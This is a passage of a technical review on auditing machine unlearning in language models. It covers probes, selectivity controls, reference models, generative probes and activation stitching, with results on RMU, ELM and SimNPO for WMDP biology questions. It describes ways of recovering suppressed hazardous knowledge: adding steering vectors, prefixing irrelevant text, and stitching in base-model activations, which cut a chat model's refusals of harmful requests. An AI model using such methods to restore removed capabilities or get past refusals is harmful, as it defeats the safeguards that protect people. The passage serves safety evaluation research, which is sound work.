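| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network is almost as accurate on the meaningless ones, which it can only memorize. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, although their 71.2% accuracy on the meaningless tags shows that they memorize a good deal too. Stronger weight penalties and fewer fitting examples could both raise selectivity. Selectivity also matters when choosing a layer, since ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second on the real tags but 5.4 points less selective.

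For multiple-choice questions, a useful control needs something that recurs across questions. If every question gets its own random letter, nothing the probe learns in fitting carries over to new questions, and the check is no different from shuffling the labels. In beekeeping questions, the varroa mite, a common parasite, may often be the right option, so an option probe could learn to favor any mention of it. The auditor can give each recurring phrase a random right-or-wrong label and measure how well the probe learns these labels.

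A related control is to shuffle labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. Shuffling labels among activations at the same position preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the real labels still beat those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. An auditor probing for beekeeping knowledge could likewise shuffle labels within subtopics such as hive diseases and queen rearing.

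Researchers disagree about how much selectivity shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because the best strategy for it is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, though the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Its explanation is that the model's representation can itself make random labels easier to learn. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since the probe may or may not have relied on irrelevant features. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations. Probes score better on it if they are simple or need few examples,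 and the paper found that it did not require the tuning that selectivity does.

For a capability audit, how the auditor divides the questions probably matters more than any of these measures. If a fitting question about how long a worker bee takes to develop reappears in other words as a scoring question, the probe can reuse the answer. The auditor should therefore hold out whole subtopics, and might fit on questions about hives, honey and queens, score on questions about diseases, and then rotate which subtopic is held out. In Rupa and Andy's tests, a probe fitted on one memorized passage and one paraphrase reached 100% on every model by recognizing the words. They had to hold out entire passages to learn anything about memorization in general.

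### Comparing the original and reference models

Even a sound score on unseen subtopics needs a baseline for comparison, because general knowledge and features that exist before training can raise it. Rupa and Andy ran their probe on an untrained copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. The gap they use as evidence of memorization averaged 0.188 across its layers, compared with 0.323 in the trained model. More than half of the gap was therefore present in a network that could not have memorized anything. The trained model's gap peaked in the middle layers and the random network's in the first, a difference that the averages don't show.

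A reference model should have knowledge of ordinary biology and lack only knowledge of beekeeping, so an untrained network is a weak substitute. The auditor fits a separate probe on each model, using the same questions, candidate layers and penalty settings. The scores in this table are invented to show what conclusion each pattern would justify.

| Original | Unlearned | Reference | Conclusion |
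|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 55% | 35% | The unlearned model holds readable knowledge beyond what a model without the subject would show |
| 67% | 36% | 35% | This probe finds no leftover knowledge |
| 67% | 55% | 54% | The score is no evidence of leftover knowledge, because general knowledge or clues could explain it |
| 30% | 28% | 27% | The probe barely detects knowledge that is certainly present, so the audit is uninformative |

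A score well below chance also needs attention. If a right-or-wrong probe is wrong 90% of the time on new examples, reversing its answers makes it right 90% of the time. Rupa and Andy found such reversals in models trained to defeat a probe, and warn that an auditor who looked only at raw accuracy would wrongly record an erasure. They suggest reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. That number then needs to be compared with the result from shuffled labels treated the same way, as their 92.9% figure shows.

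### Does the probe learn the subject from its own labels?

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) object to any test that uses labeled examples of the forgotten material. They argue that such a test may "construct a new forget class decision region" even when the model retains little of the class. On this view, a probe may succeed only because the auditor's labeled examples taught it the class.

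Their own test for image classifiers uses no real pictures until the final scoring. They feed random vectors into the classifier's last layer. If the layer confidently assigns a vector to a kept class, they give it that label, and they label the vectors with the least confident predictions as the forgotten class. They then retrain only the last layer on these vectors and check whether it recognizes real pictures of the forgotten class. Several unlearning methods failed this test. But Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that a class can also come back because general features happen to suit it, so they too still compare each result with a retrained model.

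The objection applies fully to image classes, because labeled pictures of horses help a probe recognize other horses, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. It applies less to facts, because fitting a probe on the fact that worker bees develop in 21 days gives it no information about which mite spreads which virus. If the scoring questions cover different facts from the fitting questions, the probe can learn from the labels how the model represents right answers and how right answers tend to be worded, but it can't learn the missing facts. General knowledge and clues in the wording may still carry over to the scoring questions, and the reference model is used to measure that.

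An auditor can go further and fit a letter probe without any beekeeping labels. Letters mean the same in every subject, so the auditor can fit the probe on questions about history, law and physics and score it on beekeeping. A high score would be strong evidence that the beekeeping knowledge remains, since no labeled beekeeping questions were used to fit the probe. A low score would be only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because unlearning may have moved the activations for beekeeping questions to a region where a probe fitted on other subjects no longer works, even if the answers remain readable there.

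In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided the objection in a similar way. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which several rules express the same hidden symbol, then trained them further on text that never used some of the rules. They compared a model's activations when a kept rule appears in the context with its activations when a deleted rule for the same symbol appears. This comparison needs no classifier, so nothing is learned from labels. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but the two sets of activations stayed nearly identical until the models had trained for orders of magnitude longer. The models were small and the training was ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning, but the results show that a model can stop producing something long before its activations change.

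### How outputs can be silent while activations are informative

The last step of a language model makes it easy for information in the final activation R to have no effect on the output. The model multiplies R by a matrix W and adds an offset, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which the probe also uses. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 7, 6 and 5.

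Suppose that moving an activation along some direction v raises or lowers all the scores equally. The model can then carry any amount of information along v without affecting the next token, but a probe that reads the activation directly would still find it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues hid features by giving them output weights of zero. Here, movement along v may change the scores, but the change cancels because it is the same for every token.

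Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into a theorem. They call v ε-insensitive if, apart from a shift common to all tokens, a unit step along v changes no score by more than ε. Let S be the sensitive content, C the text so far and Z the next token. Let μ_S be the average position along v for a given S, and τ² the variance of the noise around it. They prove two bounds:

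I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. N(μ_S) measures how widely the positions spread, and equals their variance if they follow a bell curve. If that variance is 15 times the noise variance, the first bound guarantees that the activation carries at least 2 bits of information about S. If ε is zero, the second bound implies that the next token adds no information about S beyond what the text so far provides. The first bound depends on the layers that produce the activation and the second on the output matrix, so training can reduce the second to zero without changing the first.

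The theorem shows that a model can be silent about information that has not been erased, but it does not show that any particular unlearning method works this way. Its assumptions are idealized. It requires noise independent of the prompt, but the prompt fully determines a real model's activations. And if S can take only four values, as with an answer letter, N(μ_S) is zero and the first bound guarantees nothing. The cancellation in the softmax depends on neither assumption.

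### What a failed probe rules out

If a probe scores no better on the audited model than on the reference model, the auditor has found no linear readout of that label at those layers and token positions for those prompts. The probe could still miss knowledge that is encoded nonlinearly, appears at other layers or token positions, or is detectable only with other labels or prompts.

A probe must be limited in what it can compute. The text of a beekeeping question determines the correct answer, so in terms of mutual information, the text already contains that answer. So do the activations of a model that knows nothing about bees, as long as they preserve the text. Mutual information places no limit on the computation needed to extract the answer, so by that measure no capability could ever be absent.

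Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a chosen family of readers, V. The V-information that an activation H carries about a label Y is

I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | H)

Here H_V(Y | H) is the lowest average value of −log p(correct label) that any probe in V can achieve with the activation, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average that any probe in V can achieve without it. With four equally common letters, H_V(Y) is 2 bits. If the best linear probe averages 1.6 bits, the activation carries 0.4 bits of linearly usable information about the letter. A larger family that includes the linear probes will find at least as much information, so a result of zero for linear probes doesn't limit how much other probes could find.

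Usable information can also grow as a model computes. Xu and colleagues cite an encrypted message, which is useless to an ordinary reader until someone decrypts it, although decryption adds no new information. Similarly, a linear probe may be unable to read an answer at layer 10 but able to read it at layer 20, which is why the procedure covers every layer. Their framework also provides error bounds. For simple linear predictors, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

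*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a concept from activations, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. This result applies to the kind of loss that logistic regression minimizes. Classes with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart.

Suppose right options cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and wrong options around (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers in each cluster. Both classes average (0, 0), so logistic regression gives the activations no weight. But multiplying the two coordinates still separates the classes, because the product is positive for right options and negative for wrong ones.

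Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use the same arrangement to show that a linear classifier with four classes can recover such a label by identifying which quadrant a point lies in. They argue that a language model's output layer, though linear, can likewise use information that a linear probe cannot find, because it chooses among many tokens through a softmax. They also prove, under some restrictions, that the label does not leak in this way when the later classifier has only two classes.

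Pooling different kinds of question can also hide a signal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to remove signs of a chest tube from numerical summaries of chest X-rays, but attackers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. In a beekeeping audit, right answers might lie in one direction for questions on disease and in the opposite direction for questions on honey. The two would cancel when averaged across the whole set, so a probe fitted to all the questions would fail even though one fitted to either subtopic would work. An auditor with enough questions should therefore also fit probes within subtopics.

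Probe accuracy also depends on the prompt. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found that putting Hindi filler text before the questions raised probe accuracy on a model unlearned with ELM. Running the probe only on the plain questions would have underestimated what that model retained.

The choice of label can matter even when the probe is linear. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix at each layer to produce the words of the correct answer, instead of choosing among four letters. They report that it recovered hazardous content from an RMU model in which Li and colleagues had found little using multiple-choice probes. This decoder is also a linear map followed by a softmax, so its success came from using a different label and reading many token positions. They also trained it on 80% of the questions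 with their answers, so a reference model is at least as necessary here as for the simpler probe.

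## What linear probes catch and what they miss

In March 2024, Li and colleagues used linear probes to check whether RMU had removed hazardous knowledge from their models or only hidden it. The probes recovered almost nothing, and the researchers concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". In an appendix, they reported that fine-tuning an unlearned model on cybersecurity text restored its cybersecurity score, which gave reason to doubt that conclusion. However, that run used an earlier version of the method and had no control model to measure how much the model had learned from the text itself. Experiments from 2026 give stronger evidence that RMU left much of the biology knowledge in place and that the probes missed it.

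### Three negative results on RMU

Li and colleagues trained a four-way probe at every layer on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. Each half had about 640 biology questions and about 990 cybersecurity questions. For both subjects and across model sizes, accuracy was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. They plotted the accuracies but did not list the values. With 640 test questions, a guessing probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so a biology accuracy of 27% at one layer would be indistinguishable from chance.

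Two other groups have since found similar results. Sharma and Trivedi's letter probe reached 33% on RMU, slightly above its scores with shuffled labels. Jang and colleagues probed RMU layer by layer and recovered nothing meaningful. The low scores are therefore unlikely to be due to faulty code or an unlucky fit.

The letter probe looks even less useful when compared with the models' own answers. On Sharma and Trivedi's figures, it beat the model's own answers by 2 percentage points for the original, 3 for RMU, 7 for SimNPO and 8 for ELM. It did catch SimNPO, scoring 53%, but that model already answered 46% of the questions correctly when simply asked. The probe reads the activation just before the model answers, which may be why it mostly reproduces the answer.

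Jang and colleagues also reworded the questions as conversations and poems and translated them into other languages. RMU's score stayed between 26% and 34%, and they classed RMU as robust unlearning. Ordinary answers, reworded questions and probes would then all have given an auditor evidence of removal. But all three depend on what the model computes after RMU has scrambled its activations. If the scrambling blocks retrieval of knowledge still stored in the model, all three will miss that knowledge, so their agreement adds little evidence that it was removed.

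One result hints at leftover knowledge. When left to reply freely, the RMU model gave a valid letter on only 37% of the questions. The letter it ranked highest was right on 39% of these, compared with 25% of the rest. RMU may have scrambled the model's representations of some questions thoroughly and others hardly at all. A probe fitted to the whole set would then mix the two groups, which would weaken the signal. The evidence is weak, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full benchmark without any knowledge of the subject.

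### Undoing the scrambling with one vector

Sharma and Trivedi tested for retained knowledge without a classifier. They computed the unlearned model's average activation on biology questions from WMDP and subtracted its average on MMLU questions. The difference is a single direction, which for RMU should largely reflect the scrambling. They removed that direction from the activations at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and scored the model's answers on 891 held-out questions.

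In a second version, they measured the average difference between the original model's activations and the unlearned model's, then added it to the activations for every question, doubling it for RMU.

| Model | Letter probe | Own answers | After removing its own direction | After adding the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33% | 31.0% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| ELM | 32% | 24.1% | 39.4% | – |
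| SimNPO | 53% | 44.7% | – | 59.8% |

Random vectors of the same length changed all three scores by at most two points. MMLU scores did not fall, so the edits did not work by disrupting the model in general.

Although the second version uses the original model, the original could not have supplied the answers, because the added vector is identical for all 891 questions and one fixed vector cannot contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. RMU's 55.2% must therefore come mostly from what RMU's own layers can still do. Its 48.9% in the first version is less conclusive, because it is only three points above the longest-option strategy's score, and a model whose activations have recovered could again use clues such as option length. ELM's 39.4% is even less conclusive for the same reason.

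A score of 55.2% is about three quarters of the original model's lead over chance by the recovered-share formula, while the letter probe recovered 19%. With a limit of 20%, the model would have passed the probe test even though adding one vector could largely restore the capability.

A simplified example suggests how this can happen. Suppose one unit in layer 12 of a model stores how long a worker bee takes to develop. The layer first rescales the incoming activation to length 1. If the rescaled activation overlaps with the direction for "worker bee development" by more than 0.5, the unit switches on and writes "21 days" into the activation. On an ordinary question the overlap is 0.9, so the unit switches on.

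Now suppose that unlearning adds a vector at layer 7 that is ten times as long as the activation and points in an unrelated direction. After rescaling, the overlap falls to 0.9 ÷ √101, or about 0.09, so the unit stays off and never writes "21 days". A probe at layer 20 cannot detect the answer because it is absent from the activations, and neither can a probe at layer 7, which comes before the layer that retrieves the answer. The fact is still intact in the weights of layer 12, and subtracting the added vector makes it available again.

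Real models spread facts over many units, but Li and colleagues' account of RMU fits this picture. Their first version, CUT, pushed activations in a direction associated with novices. In further tests, they found that the direction didn't matter and that the effect came from making the activations larger, so they switched to a random direction.

The example also shows that even a well-fitted probe can miss knowledge stored in the weights, because that knowledge affects the activations only when the model retrieves it. An auditor can partly compensate by removing the model's own average shift from the activations, as Sharma and Trivedi did, and then repeating both the questions and the probe. This requires write access to the activations but not access to the original model. It suits methods that add a roughly constant disturbance, but there is no reason to expect it to undo every other kind.

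### What counts as chance for the option probe

Sharma and Trivedi's option probe scored 48% on RMU and 51% on ELM. It may have caught what the letter probe missed, but they don't make clear how they scored it, so we can't tell whether those numbers are high.

There are three obvious possibilities. If the probe picks the most promising of the four options in each question, guessing earns 25%. If it judges single options, and the test contains equal numbers of right and wrong ones, guessing earns 50%. If it judges all the options as they come, three quarters of them are wrong, and calling every option wrong earns 75%. The last possibility is unlikely, since even the original model's 63% would then be worse than a constant answer. The other two lead to opposite conclusions about RMU and ELM:

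| Model | Option probe | Recovered share if chance is 25% | Recovered share if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% | 61% | −15% |
| ELM | 51% | 68% | 8% |
| SimNPO | 59% | 89% | 69% |

If chance is 25%, both models kept most of the information the probe can detect in the original model. If chance is 50%, both scored near chance, but the test would also be a poor one because the original model would score only 13 points above chance.

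The paper's wording suggests that the chance level for the option probe is 25% rather than 50%. Sharma and Trivedi give a chance level of 0.25 and a shuffled-label range of 0.23 to 0.28 for their linear probes, then report the letter and option results in the same sentence. They also take the results as evidence that some knowledge remains, which would make little sense for RMU and ELM if chance were 50%. But the shuffled-label range could apply only to the letter probe. A shuffled-label score for the option probe would settle the question, because it would be close to either 25% or 50%.

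Even with chance accuracy at 25%, option length could explain much of the two scores. The option probe is therefore weaker evidence than the added vector that the RMU model retained knowledge. An auditor who uses an option probe should publish its scoring rule along with its shuffled-label score.

### When the prompt decides the result

ELM is a clearer case of a missed capability. The letter probe reached 32% on it, barely above the shuffled-label range, and the model's own answers were no better than guessing. When Jang and colleagues placed irrelevant text before each question, the ELM model answered 57.3% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 66.5% for the original model on the plain questions, a recovered share of 78%. Probe accuracy also rose, so the answer had become readable in the activations as well as in the output.

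Most of the usual objections do not apply to this result. The model gave the answers itself, so a probe could not have learned them from its labels, and 57.3% is well above the longest-option strategy's score. The effect also appeared in ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3 models, which scored between 47% and 59% with the same passage. Other irrelevant passages raised the Zephyr version's score to only about 39%.

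Jang and colleagues do not identify the cause. ELM trains a model to continue hazardous text as a novice would, which requires the model to recognize such text. An unusual opening may interfere with that recognition and bring back the original behavior. The earlier probe result was correct for the plain questions, but it did not support the broader claim that the knowledge was gone.

Auditors can reduce this risk by running the probe under several prompts and choosing the one that works best on the validation questions, as they would choose a layer. Some risk remains because they may not think of the prompt that works. Changing the prompt also doesn't replace the other checks, because the passage that unlocked ELM did nothing for RMU, while removing a direction helped RMU more than it helped ELM.

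### Probes that write out the answer

A letter probe measures only the model's choice among four options. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this is too narrow, because a removal method can disturb the ranking of the four letters at one position and leave the content readable everywhere else. Their generative probe writes out the answer in words and starts as a copy of the model's output matrix.

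For WMDP, they removed the wrong options from the biology questions and made the questions open-ended. They trained the probe for up to 50 passes through the training data, stopping early if it no longer improved, and counted only errors on the words of the answer. The probe then generated answers to the held-out fifth, about 255 questions, and another language model graded how much hazardous knowledge each answer contained.

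RMU had the best (lowest) multiple-choice score of the methods Reisizadeh and colleagues compared, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, the method that SimNPO simplifies. The order reversed under the generative probe, where RMU was substantially more vulnerable than the others. Models treated with SimNPO, NPO and a third method revealed almost nothing in their ordinary written answers, but the probe recovered a good deal from their inner layers. The paper gives the probe results as curves, so it is hard to state precisely how much the probe recovered.

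They found similar gaps on two other benchmarks. One tests whether Llama-2-7B has forgotten a set of news articles. When prompted with the start of an article, models treated with three of the methods reproduced almost none of the rest, scoring between 0 and 0.3 on a measure where the original model scored 56.3. Probes on their inner layers still recovered substantial passages. For example, when asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three unlearned models gave 2004, 2001 and 2000. A probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005, for all three.

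Probes that train the model's output matrix caught leaks that letter probes had missed, but they are also more likely to produce false alarms. A letter probe on Zephyr-7B has about 16,000 weights, while the output matrix has about 131 million (4,096 for each of 32,000 tokens). The matrix starts from values that already turn activations into sensible text, which makes training much easier, but it is large enough to learn the subject's vocabulary and typical answers from a thousand examples. A grader that gives partial credit may then reward an answer that is merely plausible.

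The second of the two benchmarks, TOFU, shows how this could happen. It has 400 questions, 20 about each of 20 fictitious authors. Unless the split kept each author's questions together, the probe trained on about 16 questions about an author and was scored on the other four. If the probe learned an author's country or genre from the training questions, that would help it with the rest. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run the probe on a model that had never seen these fictitious authors, so their results cannot show how much the probe read from the model and how much it learned in its own training.

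RMU changes only layers 6 to 8 of Zephyr-7B, so the activations at layers 1 to 5 are identical to the original model's, and any probe on those layers must score the same on both models. If an auditor picks the best layer from the whole network, the unlearned model's score can never fall below the original's best score in layers 1 to 5. A high score in those layers is no evidence that unlearning failed to change the activations, so the auditor should report scores from the first edited layer onwards separately.

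Reisizadeh and colleagues call the generative probe a strictly stronger measure of leakage than a classification probe. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that it can find knowledge a classification probe misses. The two probes overlap, but a classification probe can also find knowledge that a generative probe misses, so neither replaces the other. People often recognize the right answer in a list when they could not have produced it, and a model's activations may likewise favor the right option without containing enough information to write it out.

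### Outdated code

Software libraries sometimes withdraw old commands, and developers may want a code model to forget them. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested four unlearning recipes on code models with about 7 billion weights. The models largely stopped writing the old commands when asked directly, but at every stage of unlearning, linear probes could separate deprecated code patterns from current ones about as well as in the base model. A small fine-tune brought the old commands back in two model families and for two libraries.

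The fine-tuning result supports the view that the recipes only suppressed the old commands. The probe result adds little evidence about unlearning if the text given to the models contained either an old command or its replacement. A probe could then tell the two apart by spelling, even in a model that had never learned which was out of date, so any competent model would be expected to match the base model's score. Probing a model trained before the library changed would test whether spelling alone explains the score, because that model's training data would include the old commands but not the fact that they were obsolete.

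### Image classifiers

The best evidence for linear probes comes from image classifiers. Yong and colleagues used seven unlearning methods to make a small network trained on CIFAR-10 forget the class "airplane". They then froze each resulting network and fitted a new linear output layer on pictures from all ten classes with their original labels.

| Model | Output accuracy on airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Probe accuracy on kept classes |
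|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

Six of the seven methods almost completely stopped the network from naming airplanes. For four of those six, a linear probe, trained as a new output layer, recognized 70–83% of the airplanes, at least 25 percentage points more than in the retrained network. An auditor who checked only outputs would have passed all four methods, but the probe detected their failure without harming the network's other abilities.

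By these definitions, Yong and colleagues scored the probe on airplane pictures they had also used to fit it. That would make the result worthless with language models, but it matters much less here. The probe had 50,000 pictures to fit and only 512 numbers per picture, so it could not memorize them.

The last column helps interpret the scores of the two methods that landed a little above the retrained network. With UNSIR, the probe recognized only 23.9% of the kept classes, so the method's 54.2% reflects general damage to the network's features rather than moderately successful forgetting. Boundary Shrink caused the same kind of damage to a lesser degree. An auditor should therefore always run the probe on knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

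The retrained network's 45.1% is far below the 77% that Gao and colleagues measured with a linear probe on the same image collection, also after retraining without one class. The two studies may have left out different classes or trained their networks differently. Yong and colleagues fitted their probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate, so longer fitting might have raised the score. They also started from a network already trained on other images. SSD's 70.2% is far above 45.1% but below 77%, so using Gao and colleagues' figure as the reference would reverse the verdict on SSD.

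SCRUB is the only method that left the model's other abilities intact and that the probe could not distinguish from retraining. But the similarity measure set SCRUB apart from retrained networks and put POUR-P among the methods closest to retraining, although POUR-P had the highest probe score. The results can differ because a method can change whether one boundary separates airplanes from everything else, which the probe tests, with little effect on the arrangement of all the pictures, which the similarity measure compares, or the reverse.

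Ranking the networks by how fast they relearned gave a third order. Yong and colleagues showed the networks five airplane pictures and counted the training passes each needed to recognize 90% of new airplanes. SCRUB needed 4 or 5. Some retrained networks never reached 90%, and those that did needed 44 to 48. SCRUB had probably just learned to answer "airplane" to everything, since its accuracy on every other class had fallen to 0% by then, so its speed is weak evidence that the probe missed something. Amnesiac had a probe score of 74.7% but did not relearn in any of three runs, so a high probe score does not guarantee quick relearning, even where the features are plainly still there.

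### Why a class is easier to read than a fact

Linear probes caught four of the six networks that had stopped naming airplanes, but the letter probe passed both RMU and ELM. Two differences between the tasks probably explain most of this difference in results.

A model can retain information that doesn't affect its output. The last layer of the airplane classifier turns 512 numbers into ten scores, so at least 502 independent directions in the activation have no effect on those scores. Features can remain along these directions, and a linear probe is the right tool for finding them.

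Unlike the classifier's, a language model's last layer has more outputs than inputs. Zephyr-7B's turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, so in general every direction in the input changes some score. A direction that shifts all the scores equally would still leave the output probabilities unchanged, as in the theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues, but training would have to create it. It is often easier to intervene in earlier layers, as RMU and ELM do, and prevent the answer from reaching the last layers. The feature is then missing from the output, as it is in the classifier, but it may never have been computed in the final activation, where the classifier still has it.

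The second difference is in what the model has to do. A picture of an airplane contains the airplane, so the model can identify it from general features without retrieving other information.

A question about worker bees does not reveal the answer, 21, so the model must recall the number from its weights, match it to one of the options and convert the match into a letter. Unlearning can disrupt any of these steps. A letter probe needs all three steps to have worked, an option probe needs the first two, and a generative probe needs only the first. This order is consistent with the RMU results, where the letter probe found the least, but it is not a firm explanation because there are doubts about the option probe's scoring and the generative probe's training.

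A probe can learn to recognize airplanes from labeled examples, but the examples cannot supply a missing fact, so a probe for facts can only read out what the model itself recalls.

The main risk when probing for image classes is a false alarm, because general features let a probe recognize a class the network never learned. Probes for facts tend to err the other way, missing knowledge that the model holds but fails to retrieve for the input text. Hazardous knowledge consists mostly of facts and procedures, so a probe's success at detecting image classes a model was meant to forget is poor evidence that it would detect virology knowledge. A score on held-out facts well above a reference model's is still strong evidence that the knowledge remains. A low score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or only the ability to retrieve it. Distinguishing the two requires a test in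 which the later layers process activations they can use.

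## Stitching in the original model's activations

Stitching tests the unlearned model's later layers on activations they may still be able to use, those of the original model. The original model is the donor and the unlearned model is the receiver. If H_d(x) stands for the donor's activations after layer l on text x, and R_{l+1:L} for the receiver's layers from l + 1 to the last layer L, then

stitched output = R_{l+1:L}(H_d(x))

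The auditor has to choose which token positions to overwrite. Later layers at each position also draw on earlier positions, so if only the last position is overwritten, those layers still use the receiver's own activations for the rest of the question. For written answers, the auditor also has to decide whether to overwrite the words the model generates. Sharma and Trivedi stitched activations from the base version of Llama-2-7B into its safety-trained chat version. When they overwrote the prompt and every generated word, refusals of harmful requests fell to 3% from layer 15 onwards, but when they overwrote only the prompt, the model kept refusing at every depth.

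Two controls tested whether the effect came from disruption. At layer 10, the full stitch cut refusals from 97% to 28%, while random noise of the same size left them at 98%. Base-model activations from an unrelated text produced gibberish 97% of the time. But of 100 responses with the full stitch, only 34 complied and 38 were degenerate, so the fall in refusals overstates how much of the old behavior came back.

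### Why versions of one model fit together

Stitching began as a way to compare separately trained networks. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another. Joined directly, the hybrid got more than 99% of pictures wrong. The units in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same features in different units. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore trained a linear map, the stitching layer, to translate between the two networks. With it, a hybrid joined at the second layer had an error of 46%, close to the intact network's 43%.

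Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure. For early layers B and late layers A_{>l} of a network A,

stitching penalty = min over s of Loss(A_{>l} ∘ s ∘ B) − Loss(A)

where s ranges over simple connectors, such as linear maps. The restriction matters because a powerful connector could learn the task itself. As a check, they stitched in an untrained network with random weights and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

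Even a linear connector can learn enough from its labels to make a stitched model score well when the first network has no relevant knowledge. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to name the color of plain colored images and another to recognize handwritten digits in gray. They joined the two with a trained connector and tested the hybrid on the plain colors, each paired with one digit label. It scored 100%, although the images contained no digits. The ten colors form ten clusters, and the connector only had to map each cluster to a region that the digit network assigns to its paired digit. Ten clusters of random noise worked as well. The same objection applies to probes, which also learn from labels.

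Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter way to train the connector. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations match those for a real picture. They then train the connector on these generated images to reproduce the second network's responses. If the second network relies on features that the first does not use, its responses to the generated images will differ from its responses to the real ones, and the connector will do badly on ordinary pictures. In their tests on image classifiers, networks that relied on different cues no longer appeared similar.

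None of this affects direct substitution, which has no connector to train. It works between an original model and its unlearned version because unlearning starts from the original's weights and usually leaves the layout of the activations intact.

### Who supplied the answer?

Sharma and Trivedi stitched the original Zephyr-7B into its three unlearned versions and scored all 1,273 public biology questions. The original scores 65.0%.

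| Receiver | Layer | Own answers | All positions stitched | Last position only | Last five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6 | 30.6% | 63.2% | 30.7% | 29.9% |
| RMU | 7 | 30.6% | 65.8% | 30.3% | 29.0% |
| ELM | 7 | 24.3% | 62.5% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| SimNPO | 14 | 46.0% | 65.4% | 47.5% | 52.1% |

The stitched model's correct answers seem to come mostly from the donor's activations, not from knowledge left in the unlearned model. Sharma and Trivedi tested this by giving the donor the same question with the options shuffled, so that the correct answer moved to a different letter. The stitched model chose the letter that was correct in the donor's version 60.6–64.0% of the time, and the letter that was correct in the receiver's version only 11.0–12.6% of the time.

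Ordinary mistakes would produce even that small share of matches with the receiver's key, so the receiver's own processing of the question contributed nothing. For RMU at layer 7, the stitched model matched the donor's key on 63.8% of the questions. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong letters, it would choose each on 12.1% of the questions, and it matched the receiver's key on 11.8%.

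Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the donor's activations carry the answer into the receiver. The control supports a slightly weaker claim. Once the auditor has overwritten every position, the later layers can respond only to the donor's version of the question, so the result could hardly have been different. They would choose the donor's letter whether the donor had already worked out the answer by layer 6 or had passed on only a clear reading of the question, leaving the receiver's later layers to recall the answer.

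The results for the last position favor the second explanation for RMU and ELM. If the donor's activations at the end of the prompt had already contained the answer, overwriting that position with them should have helped, but it did not. This evidence is weak, because scrambled activations at the earlier positions might have interfered with the answer.

### Locating the edit

RMU changes only layers 6 to 8, so stitching at layer 5 or earlier has no effect, and stitching at layer 8 or later rebuilds the original model exactly. Only layers 6 and 7 are informative to an auditor. ELM changes layers 5 to 8, so its informative layers are 5 to 7. For both methods, full recovery from layer 8 onwards is guaranteed.

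If stitching succeeds at an earlier layer, the edit may lie before the cut, or the edited layers after the cut may be unable to override the donor's activations. Sharma and Trivedi therefore also test the reverse by putting unlearned layers into the original model. An edit is localized to certain layers if restoring them removes its effect and inserting their unlearned versions into the original model creates it.

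| Change | Biology score |
|---|---|
| RMU with original layer 6 restored | 63% |
| RMU with original layer 7 restored | 62% |
| RMU with original layer 8 restored | 47% |
| Original with any one RMU layer | 64–66% |
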